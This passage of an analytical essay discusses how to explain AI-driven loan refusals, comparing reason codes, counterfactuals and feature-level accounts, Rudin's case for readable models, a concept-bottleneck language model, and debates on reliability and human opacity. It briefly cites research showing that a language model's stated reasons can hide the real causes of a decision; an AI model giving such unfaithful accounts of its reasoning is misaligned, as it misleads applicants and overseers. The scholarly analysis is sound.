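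|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 30 | 38 |
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Income | 25 | 28 | 40 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant loses 20 points on payment record, 15 on debt and 3 on income, so the two principal reasons would be late payments and debt. Compared with everyone, the applicant loses 28, 10 and 15 points, so low income replaces debt as the second reason. Under the commentary, the lender may use either method. As with Lipton's contrastive questions, the correct answer depends on the comparison, and the applicant may not know which comparison the lender used.

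A language model has no such table of points. In circulars of 2022 and 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons, and that a lender can't just tick the nearest item on a standard form if it does not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew this guidance in 2025, but the withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, including the requirement that reasons be specific.

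The standard form shows why that requirement matters. Its sample reasons include "length of residence" and "temporary or irregular employment". If a model penalised an applicant for having moved from abroad, the lender could tick "length of residence" and the notice would look ordinary.

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205 of 2024, went further than the federal rules. It called for a statement of the principal reasons for a decision, how and how much the AI system contributed, and the types and sources of data used. It also called for opportunities to correct the data and appeal. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189, so the 2024 text is an example of a fuller duty but not a guide to what Colorado now requires of lenders.

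### Three answers to the refused applicant

Suppose the lender has examined the refusal in all the ways described so far and drafts three letters. The first gives a feature-level account:

> When the model processed the text about your two late card payments, a feature labelled "problems with credit and payments" had a high value. It strengthened a later feature that raised the score of "refuse". When we removed the first feature, the model approved your application. A feature labelled "immigration" was also active, but removing it did not change the decision. The features we could interpret accounted for about 60% of the influence on the answer.

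The second uses counterfactuals:

> The model would have approved your application if you had owed 9,000 instead of 14,000, if you had earned 38,000 instead of 32,000, or if you had never paid late. Leaving out your covering letter would not have changed the refusal.

The third lists the principal reasons:

> We refused your application for these reasons: (1) two late credit card payments; (2) debts of 14,000, too high for your income of 32,000.

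The first letter is the least useful to the applicant. They can't change a feature or check what it does, and the letter never mentions debt, let alone how much would have been acceptable. Every sentence in it could be true, because the debts may have affected the decision through the 40% of the influence that the lender could not interpret. But leaving out a principal reason violates the American rules, and in Europe the letter would fail to describe how the lender used an important piece of personal data.

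The second letter is the most useful to the applicant, who can pay down 5,000 of debt or notice that a late payment on the list was a bank's mistake. The letter also gives the kind of information that the CJEU thought could be enough. However, if the lender replaces the model before the applicant has saved the money, debts of 9,000 may no longer be low enough. The letter also doesn't rank its three changes, so an American lender would have to work out which of them reflect principal reasons.

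The third letter fits the American duty best, if it is true. The easiest way to write it would be to copy the model's sentence about debts being too high for the applicant's income, but that would leave out the late payments. The religion experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues showed that a model's stated reasons can also hide something worse. The lender would therefore have to test each reason by changing that fact in the application and running the model again. The list gives the figures the model received, so a mistyped 41,000 would be obvious, but it does not tell applicants how much they would have to repay.

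A letter that combined the second and third would serve the applicant well and meet much of what the European and American duties require. It would still need to explain the AI system's role, for example whether a loan officer reviewed the refusal. No feature can supply that information, because it concerns how the lender used the network. BEUC similarly wants explanations to show whether there was effective human oversight.

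### What the risk officer and the regulator need

None of the letters shows the risk officer how the model treats other applicants, but the first does suggest something to investigate. The payments feature might respond to the word "late" wherever it occurs, including in a letter about late shifts at a hospital. The officer could check which words activate the feature across many applications, then remove those words and see which decisions change. For this purpose, the feature only has to lead to a test that the officer would not otherwise have thought of, even if it explains nothing to a customer.

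The regulator wants to know whether the move from abroad counted against the applicant. The first letter doesn't settle this, because ablating a single feature can miss a cause. The second letter gives more direct evidence, reporting that the model would still have refused the application without the covering letter, but this tests only one level of debt. The model might still refuse people from abroad at lower levels of debt than other applicants. To check, the regulator needs pairs of applications that are identical except for the move, at many levels of debt.

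If the move had been a principal reason in the third letter, the lender would have had to say so in writing, which might amount to admitting discrimination. This gives lenders an incentive not to look for such reasons, and they can avoid finding them by not running the test that would reveal them.

The AI Act gives regulators ways around this, and mostly has them examine a system's behaviour first. Under Article 74(13), the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if testing, auditing and the supplier's documents have proved insufficient. The Omnibus also allows lenders to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in their systems. This makes it easier to compare how a model treats different groups, which requires no access to the model's features.

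The EU's AI Office can now order companies to provide access to some other AI systems and explain them. These are mainly systems whose supplier also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. Such an order could cover a company's research on features, but the law does not specify any method.

### Features in regulated work

Published work on features in finance is still closer to monitoring models than to explaining decisions to customers. A risk officer could use the score for biased wording that Tatsat and Shater developed at Barclays to find applications or model outputs that need a second look. Even a neutral line scored well above zero, so the lender would have to choose a threshold and accept some false alarms, and a low score would not prove that the model is unbiased. The tool that Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini built with Capital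 One is for people who inspect text classifiers. Neither study reports using features to give customers reasons for a decision.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) tries to match explanation methods to legal duties. It rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as naming only factors that influenced the output, naming all of them, and giving similar explanations for similar cases. It then marks which properties each article of the AI Act requires and combines the ratings and requirements into a score between 0 and 1.

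SHAP, which scores each input variable's influence, got 5 for naming only real influences and 5 for not missing any. DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, also got 5 for naming only real influences, but 3 for not missing any. It got only 1 for stability, partly because its search starts from random points. An applicant who asked twice might therefore be told about debt the first time and income the second. Both answers could be true, but the difference would be hard to defend in a dispute.

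These ratings are a weak basis for choosing a method. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and although Sovrano and colleagues revised every one, the final scores reflect their judgement of the literature, not new experiments. They also warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues casts doubt on SHAP's top marks, because a SHAP score for income may not show whether earning more would help, which is a serious failure of faithfulness for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

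Sovrano and colleagues considered only methods that work on any kind of model, so they did not rate features. By their criteria, a feature-level account would be weak on stability, because dictionaries trained with different random seeds share only some of their features, and on completeness, because attribution graphs miss part of the influence on an answer. A lender citing features in a letter to an applicant would first have to show that the same reasons appeared under several dictionaries, and then translate each feature into a fact about the application. Once the lender had checked that fact by rerunning the model, it would no longer need to mention the feature in the letter.

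## Whether simple models or tested reliability can replace explanation

The lender may not need to mention features in its letter to the applicant, but it still has to know whether it can trust its model. Some critics think that when the stakes are high, explaining an opaque model from the inside is the wrong way to find out. They want the lender to instead use a model that people can read, rely on tested accuracy, or ask the model only for the kind of reasons a loan officer gives.

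### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that imitates the first.
2. If the imitation is imperfect, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and people can't tell which.
3. If the imitation is perfect, nobody needs the black box, because the explanation can do its job.
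4. In high-stakes uses, a model that people can read is usually just as accurate.
5. Organisations should therefore use readable models instead of explaining black boxes.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But a model can match the scores without calculating them the same way. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

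The evidence for the fourth premise includes a model with only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

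The first premise doesn't fit every feature-level account. The claim that ablating the payments feature changes "refuse" to "approve" is about the original network. It can be true of one refusal without providing a replacement for the model, even though it is incomplete.

However, autoencoders and transcoders are second models, so Rudin's argument does apply to attribution graphs. Without error terms, the substitute models used in these graphs can disagree with the original. The best reply is that researchers can measure the mismatch on each prompt and then test the graph's predictions on the original model. This tells them more about a particular explanation than knowing only that one explanation in ten is wrong.

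### Applications and covering letters

Rudin's evidence that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes comes mostly from tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of offences. Most of a loan application has this form. Górski notes that financial institutions often prefer simple scoring methods because their staff can work with them. A lender that uses a language model to compare debts with income should therefore have to show that the model has some advantage over a simpler method. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The lender could easily do this, and might find that it doesn't need the language model.

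The covering letter is harder to score with a simple model, because a short list of rules can't interpret free text. The lender could use a language model only to record facts from the letter, such as "irregular shifts: yes", and let a points system make the decision. The applicant could then check each recorded fact. But the language model might record "unstable work" more readily for people who mention moving from abroad, and that bias would affect the score. Someone would still have to test the model on pairs of letters that differ only in whether they mention such a move.

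Rudin's argument is weakest for tasks such as open-ended conversation, where no readable model performs nearly as well as an opaque one. Some developers have therefore tried to make language models themselves more readable.

### A language model with named concepts

A concept bottleneck model estimates how strongly each of a set of named concepts is present, then computes its output from those estimates. Guide Labs announced an 8-billion-parameter language model of this kind in *Steerling-8B* (2026). The company's technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), describes how the model works.

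The developers used AI models to tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label the training text with them. Just before Steerling computes its output, it rewrites its activation as a sum:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The last step is linear, so the score of any token $y$ divides exactly into three parts:

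$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^{\top}W_y + \hat{u}^{\top}W_y + \varepsilon^{\top}W_y$$

If the named concepts add 3 to the score of "refuse", the unnamed concepts add 2 and the remainder adds 0.5, the score is 5.5. These concepts are part of the model's own computation, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, so this step doesn't have the gap between model and explanation that Rudin describes.

The reduction in ability seems moderate. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3 after training with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the reduction did not grow as the developers used more computation.

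The gain in understanding is also limited. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. The developers kept the remainder $\varepsilon$ because removing it made the model noticeably less capable.

The exact sum also covers only the final step. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concept "Risk and Danger" contributed most to part of the answer. The sum does not show why that concept was active, because an ordinary opaque network computes the concept values. To connect the answer to the user's words, the developers use Integrated Gradients, one of the methods covered by the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

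### Hidden information and failed corrections

A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't mention, a problem called leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of models that learn from labelled concepts. In the lender's case, a concept named "employment" might also encode whether the applicant had moved from abroad. The sum would then give the correct effect for that variable but under the wrong name. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts information that bypasses the named concepts as leakage, and Steerling's unnamed concepts and remainder can carry such information.

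*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage that shuffles an image classifier's concepts so they no longer match the pictures. With ten classes, a model that relied only on what the concepts mean should then be right 10% of the time. One existing design leaked strongly in this test, while the new design showed no sign of leakage. Leakage is therefore avoidable, at least when sorting pictures into a few classes.

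Steerling's developers checked whether people recognise its concepts. They showed nine people the words most associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, participants judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they judged them incoherent. This tested the labelled text but did not test what the model's variables respond to. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) is more cautious about concept names in another concept-based text model, treating them as aids for auditors and using separate interventions to test whether the model relies on the concepts.

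If concepts have the right names and control the output, editing them should let people correct mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical messages, some of which described dangerous situations. Steerling recognised 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician and missed the other 85. The researchers then edited the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of danger. The best of their main edits corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Editing random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, which was not significantly different.

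The most successful edit switched the danger-related concepts *off*, which suggests that it disturbed the model generally rather than corrected its judgement. The test has weaknesses, though. The concept library is general, although Basu and colleagues describe it as medical. They also replaced concept values directly, while the developers' steering method adds a concept's direction at earlier layers. In the developers' tests, that method could make the model write about a chosen concept, but introducing a topic is much easier than correcting a diagnosis.

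*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), another outside study, examined why examples in a prompt made Steerling more overconfident when people described their symptoms. The concepts whose influence changed most were generic and procedural, not medical. This finding may help a developer understand a change in the model's manner, but a patient would learn little from it about the diagnosis.

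### Trusting tested accuracy

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, argues against requiring explanations from medical AI. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine aims to improve patients' health, and careful trials can show that a tool does so even if nobody knows why. Theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so hospitals that insist on explanations may choose a less accurate system because its explanation sounds plausible.

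Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a more general version in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which concerns computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. They argue that people can be justified in believing a result if the process that produced it is usually right. Evidence of this reliability can come from comparison with data, checks that the result holds under small changes in the assumptions, a good track record, and expert judgement.

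Accuracy has to come first. In the full set of 400 medical cases, Steerling missed 93 of 144 dangerous ones, and readable concepts would not make that error rate acceptable. But a test measures accuracy on a particular population. Suppose the lender's model is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of those with irregular hours. If 90% of the test applicants are salaried, its accuracy is 92.5%, but in a town where only half are salaried, it falls to 82.5%.

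London's standard covers this example because it requires testing a system for the use and population in question. But it is hard to know which differences matter. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images. The word indicated the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs, so accuracy could fall at a hospital with different equipment. Someone who knows that the network uses the word would know to test it at such a hospital.

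Past records can also make a dangerous rule look accurate. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a system that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk. A defender of reliability can point out that nobody had tested the system for that decision, but the researchers found the problem by reading a rule, without putting patients at risk in a trial.

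Lenders also never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. To measure how often its refusals are mistaken, a lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse, preferably chosen at random.

Even a perfect test on the right population would not show whether the model was wrong about a particular refused applicant. If 92.5% of decisions are correct, the people who received the other 7.5% need a way to show that theirs were wrong. The comparison with aspirin is weakest here. Doctor and patient both want the patient to recover, but a lender and an applicant can want different things, and the applicant may be contesting a claim about their own finances. Durán accepted part of this point in later work with Karin Jongsma, where they argued that reliability can justify believing a medical AI's result but is not enough to justify acting on it.

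### A double standard for machines

Human decision-makers are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people demand more transparency from algorithms than they could get from one another. If a judge's stated reasons are good enough, a machine's should be too, unless there is a relevant difference between the two cases.

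*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the classic evidence about human self-reports. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the right. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

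Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers often gave the same explanations as the participants. They inferred that people explain themselves more by using common-sense theories than by observing their own minds. Other psychologists objected that the experiments used unusual influences. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to while they solve a problem. So the reasons people give are unreliable about some causes but still have some value.

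This evidence supports the claim that humans are opaque, but it does not show that their stated reasons are good enough. If loan officers can't tell when an applicant's accent has influenced them, a regulator should distrust the officers' reasons too. Regulators can already test a bank by sending it pairs of similar applicants and checking whether it treats them differently.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli in *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* (2022). They argue that some situations, including some in automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. If a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, "it did not believe anyone was there" would be a poor explanation. Engineers would need to know which part had failed and whether other cars with the same software would fail the same way.

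There are reasons to demand more explanation from a lending model than from a loan officer. An applicant whom one officer treats unfairly may get a fair hearing from another, but a single model can repeat the same mistake at every branch. People also know roughly how other people go wrong, but that doesn't prepare them for a model that changes its answer because of a comma. And a lender can test a model in ways it can't test an officer, such as by running it again with one fact changed.

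The best response in Zerilli's defense is that an impossible standard could leave decisions to people who are worse at making them. If a model discriminated less than the officers it would replace, rejecting it because nobody could trace its features would harm applicants. This is a good argument against demanding a complete account of the network, but paired tests are easy to run, so it isn't a good argument against demanding those.

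Górski wants consumers to receive explanations modeled on a judge's justification. Such a justification is useful partly because other people can hold the judge to it. If a ruling cites a principle, lawyers can ask why the judge did not apply it in the next case. A language model's stated reason for one refusal does not constrain its next decision in this way.

### What users can check and change

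Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate this lack of commitment with an invented clinic. Staff must decide which patients with chest pain need a heart specialist the same day, and they use this score:

$$s = 1.0E + 1.0T + 0.5A - 1.0N$$

Each letter is 1 if the condition it stands for is true and 0 otherwise. $E$ is an abnormal heart tracing, $T$ is a raised level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), $A$ is being over 65, and $N$ is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with a score of 2 or more go to the specialist.

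One patient over 65 has an abnormal tracing, but the troponin result has not arrived, so the score is 1.5. When the result comes back raised, the nurse changes that one entry and the score rises to 2.5, so anyone can see why the patient goes to the specialist. After the clinic switches to a chatbot, a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its reasons sound sensible, but they include no claim that the doctor can check.

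Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable to the extent that people using it can predict, check, contest and correct what it does, and that explainability is not something hidden inside the model. They limit this claim to open-ended chatbots in everyday use, and allow that larger models could be explainable if they gave users something stable to edit. They also accept that methods for looking inside models can help experts find faults.

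The clinic example makes a persuasive case that staff need to predict how a test result will affect a decision. The doctor could rerun the chatbot with a different troponin result, but the finding might not hold for the next patient. With the score, a raised result always adds 1. This doesn't always change the decision, but staff can work out in advance when it will. A patient with the same tracing and age but a clear alternative cause, for example, would go only from 0.5 to 1.5.

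Their objection to looking inside is less convincing. They warn that researchers may impose human categories on a network and then mistake them for discoveries. Lindsey's team did group features by hand into a "Texas" group, but the researchers did not impose the model's switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento" when they intervened.

Being able to check and change a system is also not enough to explain it. Suppose the lender gives applicants a web page where they can adjust their debts, income and late payments and see the model's new decision. They could predict and contest many of its decisions. But if the model also responds to signs that someone has moved from abroad, and the page has no control for that, applicants could use it without ever finding out. The clinic's score can't have a hidden influence like this because it is calculated only from four facts and their weights.
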